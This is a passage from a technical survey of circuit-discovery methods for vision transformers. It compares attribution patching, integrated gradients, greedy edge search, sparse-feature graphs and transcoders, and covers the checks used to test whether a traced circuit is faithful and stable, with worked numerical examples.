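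$$m(s) = \min(s,\, 2.5).$$

Patching the edge lowers the logit from 2.5 to 0. But at $s = 5$, a small change in the signal does not change the logit, so the gradient is 0 and EAP gives the edge a score of −5 × 0 = 0. EAP would therefore discard an edge that supplies the entire logit. Attention can cause the same problem, because a head that gives 99% of its weight to one image patch barely changes when the match improves slightly.

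Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients, an older method for scoring inputs. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m_s$ blends of the two inputs:

$$\mathrm{EAP\text{-}IG}_{uv} = (\tilde z_u - z_u)\cdot \frac{1}{m_s}\sum_{k=1}^{m_s} \nabla_{\mathrm{in}_v}\, m\Big(\tilde x + \tfrac{k}{m_s}(x - \tilde x)\Big).$$

In a vision transformer, $x$ and $\tilde x$ stand for the patch vectors of the two images. The network makes these vectors from pixels with a linear map, so blending them amounts to fading the zebra in over its inpainted background. With five steps, and a stripe signal that grows in proportion to the blend, the example gives:

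| Method | Gradient | Estimated change in the logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EAP, at $s = 5$ | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, at $s = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5$ | (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.4 | −2.0 |
| Real patch | – | −2.5 |

The blends also make the KL divergence usable as a score. When the network runs on the clean input, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and plain EAP finds no edges. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, EAP and both versions of EAP-IG require a corrupted input aligned with the clean one, so the analyst still has to do the inpainting.

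### How good the estimates are

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with real patching in a small language model and found a weak relationship ($R^2 = 0.27$), with real effects only about half as large as the estimates. Yet EAP recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on average. A rough ranking of edges was apparently enough to find those that people had picked out. But the hand-found circuits were themselves imperfect, and a circuit that matches them may not reproduce the model's behaviour.

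EAP looked worse when Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On the subject-verb agreement task, its circuits had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had selected edges from many heads that received no input within the circuit, and removing these edges left its circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty. EAP-IG was at least as faithful as EAP on every task. On the name-completion task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching soon passed 0.8.

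EAP-IG's advantage came from agreeing better with real patching on roughly the 50 most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Overall, its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the source of the errors. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, the gradient estimate leaves out

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \text{smaller terms},$$

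where $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. Suppose the score is $s^2$ and the patch takes $s$ from 3 to 1. The real change is 1 − 9 = −8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the simple estimate is 6 × (−2) = −12. The missing term is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4, which corrects the estimate to −8.

In the language models Zhang and Wang tested, most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded, not from the patched component's curvature. Corrections based on the component alone made the estimates worse. The full correction term requires one extra backward pass, and they suggest computing it only for components where it is large relative to the first estimate.

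A single correction of this kind would not help with the saturated stripe edge, because the curve's slope and curvature are both zero at $s = 5$. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version recomputes both terms along the path from the clean value to the corrupted one, so it would reach the part of the curve where the signal matters.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) gives every edge an adjustable mask and tunes all the masks together by gradient descent, instead of scoring each edge separately. The method recovered the exact circuit in two small transformers built from known programs, and it ran on a language model with 13 billion parameters. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), its drawbacks are that it requires changes to the network's code and uses more memory.

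Syed and colleagues recommend combining the two older methods, first using EAP to remove most of the edges and then using ACDC to search the rest. In their test, this worked better than EAP alone. But ACDC can't recover an edge that EAP has already discarded, so a saturated edge would still be missing.

### When either of two edges is enough

Saturation can also hide edges from real patching. Suppose one edge carries stripe evidence from a zebra's neck and another carries it from the flank, and the receiver needs only one of them. With signals $a$ and $b$ that are 1 on the clean image and 0 on the corrupted one, its output could be

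$$m = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

Conmy and colleagues tested their method on the formula $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$, which outputs 1 if either or both of the signals $a$ and $b$ are present, and 0 if neither is. When both are present, corrupting $a$ alone leaves the output at $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 0 - 1) = 1$, and the same holds for $b$. Corrupting both lowers the output to 0.

| Method | Neck edge ($a$) | Flank edge ($b$) |
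| --- | --- | --- |
| Patching each edge alone | 0 | 0 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Greedy search, neck first | 0, dropped | −1, kept |
| Greedy search, flank first | −1, kept | 0, dropped |

The greedy search drops whichever edge it tests first, then keeps the other because it has become indispensable. Depending on the order of testing, an analyst who saw only one result would conclude either that the network recognises stripes on the flank or that it uses the neck. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but neither is complete, because removing the kept edge from the full network leaves the output at 1.

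EAP-IG credits both edges here because the blended images weaken both signals together. The signals add up to 0.4 at the first blend and 0.8 at the second, and each signal still affects the output at both blends. So EAP-IG finds the full mechanism in this example, while the search, which takes more compute, finds half of it.

Denoising, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for this kind of connection, would also reveal both edges, but it has the opposite weakness, as the dog detector showed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalized this to circuits built from three kinds of gate. Corrupting edges misses inputs to an OR gate, which needs only one of them, and restoring edges misses inputs to an AND gate, which needs them all. Either direction finds all the inputs to a gate that adds them up. A search in only one direction, such as ACDC or Vi-CD, will therefore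 miss some edges wherever a network has alternative paths to the same result.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that small differences in the data can determine which of several interchangeable edges a greedy search keeps. Żukowska and colleagues similarly interpret the partial disagreement between their circuits for the same class.

### Circuits for ImageNet classes

Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD on the supervised ViT-B and on OpenCLIP, using 128 correctly classified photographs per class and their inpainted versions as the corrupted images. They list thresholds for 20 classes. Ten are from Imagenette, a subset of easily distinguished ImageNet classes such as tench, church and parachute. The others are zebra, tabby cat and eight dog breeds.

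They compared Vi-CD with EAP, with EAP-IG at 3, 5 and 10 steps, and with random pruning. They judged each circuit by its classification accuracy. On the supervised ViT-B:

- Vi-CD kept nearly perfect accuracy with less than 10% of the edges. In a graph of 2,041 edges, that is about 200.
- EAP-IG needed substantially more edges to reach similar accuracy, and using more steps made little difference.
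- EAP stayed close to random pruning at every size.

Overall, Vi-CD's circuits were about ten times sparser than equally accurate circuits from EAP-IG, the best of the gradient methods. The OpenCLIP results followed the same pattern.

EAP does poorly on these classifiers, despite its success in language models. Saturation is a plausible reason, since removing a whole object is a large change and a gradient describes only small ones. The gradient methods used the target logit rather than the probability, so any saturation would have to come from before the final softmax, for example in the attention heads or the MLPs.

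Saturation is a less convincing explanation for the gap between Vi-CD and EAP-IG, because increasing the number of steps from 3 to 10 hardly helped. The gap more likely arises because EAP-IG scores every edge once, in the intact network, while Vi-CD measures each edge again in the circuit left by earlier removals. Ranking the edges by real patching in the intact network would help separate the two explanations. If that ranking did nearly as well as Vi-CD, errors in the gradient estimates would explain the gap. If it did no better than EAP-IG, Vi-CD's advantage would come from measuring again after each removal.

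Redundancy probably explains some of the gap too. In the stripe example, the greedy search reaches full accuracy with one edge, while EAP-IG gives two edges the same score. If a classifier has many redundant edges like these, a greedy search will find much smaller circuits by discarding the spares. A circuit a tenth of the size is much easier to read, but it doesn't necessarily describe the network ten times better. The benchmark also leaves out learned masks, which are optimized over all the edges together and might produce equally small circuits.

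Vi-CD's main practical drawback is how much computation it needs. It patches every edge at least once, and each test runs all 128 photographs through the network. With 2,041 edges, finding one circuit takes at least 2,041 × 128 = 261,248 image runs, or nearly 1.5 million with separate inputs for each head. EAP needs 256 forward runs and 128 backward runs for the same photographs. The greedy search is practical for a few dozen classes in a network the size of ViT-Base, but Żukowska and colleagues leave the largest transformers to future work.

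### Why accuracy on one class is a lenient test

Because the benchmark tests each circuit only on photographs of its own class, a zebra circuit can pass even if it would also call a horse a zebra. These invented logits show how that could happen:

| Photograph | Full network: zebra / horse | Circuit: zebra / horse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zebra | 8 / 3 | 7 / 3 |
| Horse | 1 / 9 | 7 / 4 |

The circuit is as accurate as the full network on zebras but always wrong on horses. The search could easily produce such a circuit, because it also uses only photographs of zebras. Suppose one edge carries the signal "plain brown coat", which lowers the zebra logit. This signal is absent from a zebra photograph whether or not the animal has been painted out, so patching the edge changes nothing and the search drops it. The resulting circuit contains the evidence for zebras but lacks some of the evidence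 against them.

To pass the test, the circuit still has to transmit enough information about the animal to rank "zebra" above 999 other classes. If no edge carries information from the clean image, the network in effect processes only the inpainted background and is unlikely to output "zebra". Random circuits of the same size fail the test, so the edges that Vi-CD selects do carry evidence for the class, but it is uncertain how specific that evidence is.

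Running the zebra circuit on images of horses and okapis would answer the question directly. In a related experiment in OpenCLIP, Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits for two Imagenette classes and tested the merged circuit on images of both. It could tell the two classes apart without further training. This is evidence against the worst case, since a circuit that favoured its own class on every image would interfere with the other one. But a tench and a church have almost nothing in common, so separating them takes much less specific evidence than separating a zebra from a horse.

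## Building a graph of sparse features across layers

An edge between two attention heads shows that one uses the other's output, but not whether that output concerns stripes or grass. If the nodes are sparse features, each can have a label such as "green" or "round". In 2025, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* introduced a method for linking such features from layer to layer, up to the class logit.

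### The residual replacement model

The method uses one sparse autoencoder for the residual stream at each layer. Each autoencoder expresses the stream as a sum of features plus an error term, the part it failed to reconstruct. The features and error terms are the nodes of the graph. Edges only join nodes in neighbouring layers, and each edge covers everything the network does between those layers, so attention heads and MLPs don't appear in the graph.

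To trace a circuit for one image, the program works backwards from the class logit:

1. It treats each feature as a single node for the whole image, however many patches activate it.
2. In the last layer, it keeps the $k$ features with the largest estimated effect on the class score $m$ (the class logit minus the average logit).
3. In the layer before, it adds up each feature's edge scores to the features it has already kept, and keeps the $k$ features with the largest totals.
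4. It repeats this down to the first layer.

The score for the edge from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. This estimates how much $u$ affects the class score through $d$ alone. Suppose a "green" feature has an activation of 3 and a median of 0. If each unit of it adds 0.5 to a "green apple" feature, and each unit of that adds 1 to the class score, the edge scores 1 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

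Earlier methods for language models ranked a feature by its total effect through the whole next layer. Suppose $k = 1$ and the program has kept only "green apple". The "green" feature scores 1.5 on its edge to "green apple" and a total of 0.2 on its edges to other features. A "foliage" feature scores 0.4 on its edge to "green apple" and 0.5 on its edges to each of four features that the program dropped. The older ranking would choose "foliage", with a total of 2.4 against 1.7, although most of its influence runs through features outside the circuit. The newer rule chooses "green", which has the higher score on its edge to "green apple".

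Computing these scores directly would be slow, because a feature at any of 197 positions can affect another feature at any of the same positions. The full score is a sum over all pairs of positions $i$ and $j$. Since the graph needs only the total, the program can rearrange the sum:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial m}{\partial d_j}\frac{\partial d_j}{\partial u_i}(u_i-u_i') \;=\; \sum_i \frac{\partial}{\partial u_i}\Big[\sum_j g_j\, d_j\Big](u_i-u_i'), \qquad g_j = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d_j}\ \text{held constant}.$$

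The bracket is a single number, so one backward pass gives its gradient at every position. For three later features, the program needs 3 backward passes instead of 3 × 197 = 591. This makes the method about 200 times faster, and finding a circuit for one image takes a few seconds on a single graphics card.

### Correcting the gradients

The accuracy of the edge scores depends on the gradients, which are unreliable in vision transformers. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) traced the problem to steps that multiply or divide one signal by another. In a classical convolutional network, multiplying every input and bias by its gradient and adding up the results gives exactly the output. They proved that this method counts a product of two signals twice and assigns almost zero credit to a normalised signal.

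A simplified normalisation shows why the credit disappears. Let the output be $a/(a+b)$, which is 0.75 when $a = 3$ and $b = 1$.

| | Credit for $a$ | Credit for $b$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary gradient × activation | 3 × 1/16 = 0.19 | 1 × (−3/16) = −0.19 | 0 |
| Denominator held at 4 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Doubling both signals would leave the output unchanged, so their attributions under the ordinary gradient sum to zero. LibraGrad treats the denominator as a constant when it computes gradients, along with the attention weights and the gates inside GELU, the smooth counterpart of ReLU that transformers use. This correction affects only the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same.

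Mehri and colleagues tested the correction on a ViT-B using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They hid the highest-scoring parts of each photograph first and measured how quickly the model's predictions changed. The correction raised one standard gradient method's score from 44.2 to 63.1, compared with 26.5 for a random order. The residual replacement model extends the correction to sparse features. Its autoencoders also normalise their input, so the program holds the denominator of that normalisation constant too.

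### A Granny Smith apple, layer by layer

One published circuit, with three features per layer, explains how a supervised ViT-B/16 recognises a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. In layers 0 to 5, the features respond mainly to green. Detectors for round shapes appear in layer 6, and by layer 8 a feature for round fruit has replaced them. A feature that responds only to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9, persists to the final layer and dominates the prediction.

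Many of these steps involve little computation. The researchers compared feature directions in neighbouring layers and found that the strongest edge usually joined the two most similar directions. The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote to it, so a row of "green" nodes may be one signal that the autoencoders detect again at each layer.

The strongest edge did not follow this pattern between layers 0 and 1, 3 and 4, or 8 and 9. Between layers 3 and 4, two layer-3 features seem to combine into a layer-4 feature. Their directions have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with the layer-4 feature's direction, and their sum has a similarity of 0.62. This is weak evidence that they combine, since another layer-3 feature reaches 0.68 by itself.

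The step from layer 8 to layer 9 matters most because the Granny Smith feature, which supposedly combines colour with shape, first appears in layer 9. But the error term also seems to contribute significantly to this step. So the diagram gives a plausible account of how the network recognises the apple, but leaves some of the input to its most important node unlabelled.

### The test on 1,500 photographs

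To test the method more broadly, the researchers traced circuits for 1,500 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They tried eleven circuit sizes, from no features to all of them, and combined the results into one score per measure. The table gives percentages for the supervised ViT. "Causality" is the average share of activation that later circuit nodes lose when the researchers ablate the circuit's nodes in an earlier layer.

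| Circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness | Causality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 81.0 | – |
| Neurons, older ranking and ordinary gradients | 23.0 | 95.2 | – |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4 | 94.2 | – |
| Random features | 30.2 | 78.1 | 35.6 |
| Features, older ranking and ordinary gradients | 64.9 | 94.2 | 46.9 |
| Features, new ranking and ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 93.4 | 48.6 |
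| Features, full method | 94.1 | 99.6 | 54.5 |

Circuits built from features scored clearly higher on faithfulness than those built from neurons, and traced circuits scored clearly higher than random ones. The gradient correction contributed more to the improvement than the new ranking did. With the full method, feature circuits also reached 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP.

Completeness is a poor way to tell the circuits apart. Random features score 78.1%, and 90.1% in DINOv2. Neurons chosen by the older ranking score 95.2%, even though they are slightly less faithful than random neurons.

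The 94.1% summarises faithfulness across circuits of many sizes, most of them far too large to read. It also isn't the faithfulness of the apple diagram, which keeps three features per layer.

The causality scores test the edges more directly, and they show a smaller advantage over random features (54.5% against 35.6%). The researchers also rewrote Cross-Layer Attribution, Rajaram and colleagues' search method for convolutional networks, and ran it on the same features. It scored slightly higher on causality (57.2%) but much lower on faithfulness (56.3%). It selects features that strongly affect the next layer without checking whether they affect the class logit, so its edges can be real and still miss much of what determines the prediction.

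### What averaging over patches discards

A diagram with one node per feature doesn't show where in the image each feature responds, and neither does a diagram of whole channels. Effects at different positions can also cancel. If a stripe feature adds 2 to the class score through the patches on a zebra's flank and subtracts 2 through the patches on a fence behind it, the edge gets a score of zero and the program may discard it.

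The researchers justify the averaging by arguing that neighbouring patches often carry similar features, so most exchanges between them are redundant. They acknowledge that some exchanges may matter, especially those between the patches and the class token. The diagram therefore doesn't show how evidence from the patches reaches that token.

### Transcoders

Edges in the residual replacement model depend on gradients through the network's own MLPs, which can differ from image to image. A transcoder replaces the MLP with something easier to follow. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a wide layer with few active features to imitate what an MLP does in a language model. Given the MLP's input $x$, the transcoder computes

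$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\phi$ sets most features to zero. Training minimises $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2$. A sparse autoencoder reproduces its own input, while a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

Each feature $s$ then has an encoder vector $e_s$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector $d_s$, which it adds to the residual stream. Leaving aside normalisation and routes through attention, an earlier feature $s$ contributes to a later feature $t$

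$$z_s \times (d_s \cdot e_t).$$

The activation $z_s$ changes with the image, but the second factor is a fixed weight, much like a kernel weight between two channels in InceptionV1. If $z_s$ is 2 and the weight is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6.

A property that persists through the network may still need a separate feature at every layer, like the row of green nodes in the apple circuit. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this in an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to their own layer and to every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer $j$ is

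$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i \le j} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,i\to j}\, z_i.$$

Here $z_i$ contains the features computed at layer $i$, and each pair of layers has its own decoder. An ordinary transcoder keeps only the term with $i = j$. According to *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), sharing features across layers makes the graphs much more compact, but cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train because they have so many weights.

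### Replacing the MLPs in CLIP

In April 2026, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* tested the idea on two CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. Each layer had 12,288 features. Two top-$k$ versions allowed at most 128 of these to be active at any position, and a third version used learned thresholds instead. The transcoders typically explained 89% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. In ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories, the best version explained at least 96% in layers 0 and 11 but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9.

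The transcoders then replace the MLPs, and each one's output feeds the next layer. The table gives the accuracy of this modified ViT-B/32 on 100 ImageNet classes, where the original network scored 80.4%.

| MLPs replaced | At the class token only | At the patches only | At all positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers 10–11 | 80.7 | 80.5 | 80.6 |
| Layers 7–11 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| Layers 3–11 | 80.8 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
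| All 12 layers | 80.9 | 68.7 | 68.9 |

Replacement worked in the last five layers but failed across all layers and patches, where it lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. The transcoders had learned from the original network's activations, but here they received one another's imperfect outputs, so errors accumulated. Accuracy held up when layers 7 to 9 were replaced, although reconstruction was worst there, which suggests that an error's effect depends on how many layers it still has to pass through as well as on its size. ViT-B/16 was more robust. Replacing everything with the learned-threshold transcoders lowered its accuracy from 84.3% to 83.1%, but the worst version lowered it to 70.8%.

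The success at the class token is weaker evidence for the transcoders than it looks, because the original MLPs still processed the patches and the class token could collect the results through attention. Gandelsman and colleagues had also found that CLIP loses little accuracy when averages replace the MLPs' direct contributions to the class token. Repeating this experiment with average MLP outputs at the class token would show how much of the 80.9% depends on the transcoders.

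Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while individual predictions change. On CIFAR-100, replacing every MLP at the class token changed ViT-B/32's accuracy by only 0.07 points but changed its prediction for 10.4% of the images. A circuit traced through the replacement could therefore explain a prediction the original network didn't make.

Allowing more active features helps with full replacement. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, trained ordinary transcoders for a CLIP ViT-B/32 with 1,024 active features per position, eight times as many. When they replaced all 12 MLPs and tested the network on icons for abstract concepts such as "angry", accuracy fell from 74.3% to 72.9%. The icons are simpler than photographs, which may partly explain why accuracy fell so little.

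Ding and colleagues averaged activations over patches, as in the residual replacement model, and their circuits still had 162 features per image on average. They also followed only positive edges, so their graphs leave out any feature that helps by suppressing a wrong interpretation.

### Which layers supply the class token

In a cross-layer transcoder, each MLP output is a sum over source layers, so an analyst can ask how much each layer supplied. If $c_{i \to j}$ is the part of $\hat y_j$ that comes from layer $i$'s features, its score is

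$$C_{i\to j} = \frac{c_{i\to j}\cdot \hat y_j}{\lVert \hat y_j\rVert^2}.$$

The scores for one output add up to 1. Suppose one layer contributes (3, 1) and another contributes (−1, −1), so the output is (2, 0). Their scores are 6/4 = 1.5 and −2/4 = −0.5. A negative score means that the layer's contribution reduces the total.

Most of each MLP's output at the patches came from features of its own layer. At the class token, credit was spread widely across layers, and several early layers scored at least as high as the output's own layer. The researchers interpret this spread as the class token accumulating information over many layers.

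To test the scores, they ranked the 12 source layers for each image and rebuilt the output of ViT-B/32's final MLP from only some of those layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Original network | All 12 source layers | Top layer removed | Only the top four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 74.9 | 80.6 |
| COCO | 43.1 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 60.0 |

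On ImageNet-100, four layers recovered the full accuracy, and removing the top one clearly reduced it. The other datasets provide less support. On CIFAR-100, keeping the top four layers was hardly better than removing the top one, and on COCO neither change made much difference to accuracy. The experiment altered only the final MLP's output. The other 11 MLPs and all the attention layers worked normally, so the result doesn't mean that CLIP could recognise objects with only four layers.

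The scores also don't prove that the original MLP used those early layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a small logical model with a known mechanism to show how a cross-layer transcoder can learn shortcuts that the original model doesn't use. Suppose layer 1 detects stripes, layer 5 turns stripes into "zebra", and layer 9 turns "zebra" into "African animal". A cross-layer transcoder can predict layer 9's output directly from the stripe feature, which leaves the "zebra" step out of the explanation. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this because the shortcut needs fewer active features.

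The same paper found preliminary evidence of such differences in language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied quite different circuits for the same behaviour. The class token in CLIP may really gather information from many depths, or the cross-layer transcoder may have replaced a chain of steps with direct links. Comparing its graph with one from ordinary transcoders, which can't skip layers in this way, would help decide between these explanations.

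### Reconstruction error

Neither autoencoders nor transcoders reproduce the network exactly. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, handle this by adding the difference

$$e(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$$

to the graph as a separate node. (Their transcoders are in the language part of a model that also accepts images.) The error nodes in the residual replacement model have the same purpose. They keep the accounting correct, but an error node is a whole vector with no interpretation, and it can carry any information that the features missed.

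A small reconstruction error can contain an important signal. In the earlier autoencoder example, the layer's activation was (1.9, 0.8), its reconstruction was (1.6, 1.2), and the unexplained variance was only 6%. Suppose a later unit reads the layer with weights (0.6, −0.8). It receives 0.6 × 1.9 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.5 from the real activation but 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0 from the reconstruction, so the whole signal for that unit is in the error.

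Error nodes also complicate faithfulness scores, because some of the behaviour preserved by a circuit that includes them may come from information nobody has identified. Even a circuit of only named features can depend on features outside it. Ding and colleagues had to add back 3% to 4% of the strongly active features outside their circuits before the circuits nearly restored the original logit. Random circuits of the same size failed even with all the outside features restored, so the traced features were necessary but not sufficient.

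Top-$k$ selection can also make the graph's predictions wrong, because the edges describe only the features that were active on the original image. In the autoencoder example with $k = 1$, the cat-face feature was selected because it scored 2.00, while the car-front feature scored 1.04. If removing an earlier "fur" feature lowers the cat score to 0.8, the car feature is selected instead, so the cat feature drops to zero and the car feature rises from zero to 1.04. The graph would predict a weaker cat feature and no change in the car feature.

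In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens in small language models. Removing one feature changed the selection in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, and the features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change. Repeating the selection after each predicted change reduced the typical error in the features' activations from 0.74 to 0.12 in one pair of layers, but it worsened predictions of the model's output on the one task Li tested.

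### Attention stays as it is

Transcoders replace only the MLPs, so the original attention heads still move information between positions. The graphs usually fix the attention weights at their values for the given image, which Draye and colleagues list as a limitation. A graph built this way can show what a head copied from a patch but not why the head attended to that patch.

Suppose a head gives a patch of stripes an attention weight of 0.8, and the stripes would add 3 to the zebra logit at a weight of 1. The stripes then contribute 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Suppose the head attends to this patch because an "animal" feature is active there, and the weight would otherwise be 0.1. Without the animal feature, the contribution would fall to 0.3, so that feature is responsible for 2.1 of the 2.4. A graph with fixed attention weights attributes all 2.4 to the stripe feature and none to the animal feature.

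The corrected gradients in the residual replacement model have the same limitation, because they also treat attention weights as constants. This is serious for object recognition because, in CLIP, the evidence reaches the class token mainly through the last four attention layers. These graphs can therefore show which features arrive there, but not how the network selected the patches they came from.

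## Testing whether a traced circuit is real

A circuit can score well on faithfulness without being the mechanism the network uses to recognise the object. The table lists five ways this can happen and a check for each.

| Why a good score can mislead | Check |
| --- | --- |
| Many circuits of that size would score well | Score random circuits of the same size |
| The circuit suits only the photographs used to find it | Score it on new photographs of the same class |
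| The circuit depends on a typical setting, pose or style | Score it on photographs that differ in those respects |
| The replacement values add or destroy information | Repeat the test with other replacement values |
| Very different circuits would score equally well | Repeat the search on other samples of photographs |

Researchers have tested circuits in image networks by comparing them with random circuits, running them on shifted photographs and repeating the search. The evidence that a circuit's score depends on how the ablation is done comes only from language models and toy transformers.

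### Random circuits and new photographs

Random circuits are a useful control when any damage lowers the score, as with the random features that reached a completeness of 78% in a vision transformer. They are easier to beat when the test is the faithfulness of an edge circuit. If a random circuit keeps 10% of the edges, a given path of four edges has a one in 10,000 chance (0.1⁴) of surviving. Most paths are broken, so a traced circuit could score higher largely because it is connected. The traced circuit for another class would be a stricter control, because it is also connected. If the church circuit recognised zebras nearly as well as the zebra circuit did, the zebra circuit's score would be little evidence that the circuit is specific to zebras.

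To check whether the search has overfitted, researchers can test the circuit on new photographs of the same class. Anani and colleagues instead found each of their ImageNet circuits on 50 photographs and measured its ordinary ImageNet accuracy on the same 50, so their results on other datasets are more informative.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which completes a sentence with the right person's name. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Several reasonable changes to the test altered that figure:

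- Ablating the edges outside the circuit, instead of the nodes, raised it substantially. The version that best matched the discoverers' hypothesis had a median well above 100%.
- Using activations from another prompt, instead of averages, lowered it.
- Computing the averages from more prompts raised it.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave a much higher figure than averaging the logit differences first.

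The order of averaging matters. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two zebra photographs are 8 and 1, and the circuit's are 6 and 2. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 4/4.5 = 89%. Computing a percentage for each photograph and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2 = 138%. The 89% looks good only because the circuit's excess on the second photograph partly offsets its shortfall on the first. Miller and colleagues found this problem in the name circuit, which matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

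The replacement value can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries each character's position to an attention head. Positions are the same in every text, so replacing the edge's signal with its value from another text has no effect, and the edge can be left out of the circuit. Replacing the signal with zero destroys the position information, so the circuit must then include the edge. Earlier researchers had judged automatic searches against the circuit that is correct under zero replacement, although the searches used activations from other texts. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for the searches and the reference circuit, all three searches they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

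A vision transformer also adds the same position vectors to every photograph. An edge that carried only those vectors would drop out of a circuit found with inpainted images but could remain in one found with zero ablation. Both circuits could be right, since the first explains how the network recognises a zebra once it has position information, and the second also includes the edges that supply that information. Miller and colleagues didn't test image networks, so the size of these effects in such networks is unknown.

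### Inputs unlike those in the search

A simplified account of a network can behave like the network on familiar inputs but differently on unfamiliar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023) trained transformers on balanced brackets and code completion, then simplified the models' internal representations by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar vectors. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on inputs like the training data than on tests of generalisation. Some generalised worse than the original network and others generalised better, and both kinds misrepresented it.

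A circuit is also a simplification that researchers usually check on one kind of input, though the simplifications described above were not circuits and the networks did not process images. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example outside language. A plain MLP had learned one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping only the two directions in which its activations varied most preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

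Something similar could happen to a zebra circuit. If stripes are enough to recognise nearly all the photographs used in the search, the search may discard edges that carry information about body shape. The circuit would then score well on those photographs but fail on a zebra in deep shade, which the full network might still recognise.

### Repeating the search

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, which should come with a measure of uncertainty. In three language models, they drew 100 new datasets from the original one by sampling with replacement (the bootstrap), and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

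$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The average over all models and tasks was 0.56, compared with about 0.8 for freshly generated data or paraphrased prompts. The bootstrap may be harsher because each resample repeats some examples and omits about 37% of the originals.

Part of the variation comes from the models themselves. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. An edge near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit when a few inputs change.

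The choice of settings mattered even more. For a Llama model completing a range of years, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three of their 35 distinct edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Yet they disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, so that score gives no reason to prefer either one.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Their circuits all came from gradient-based searches, so the exact figures may not apply to methods that patch every edge.

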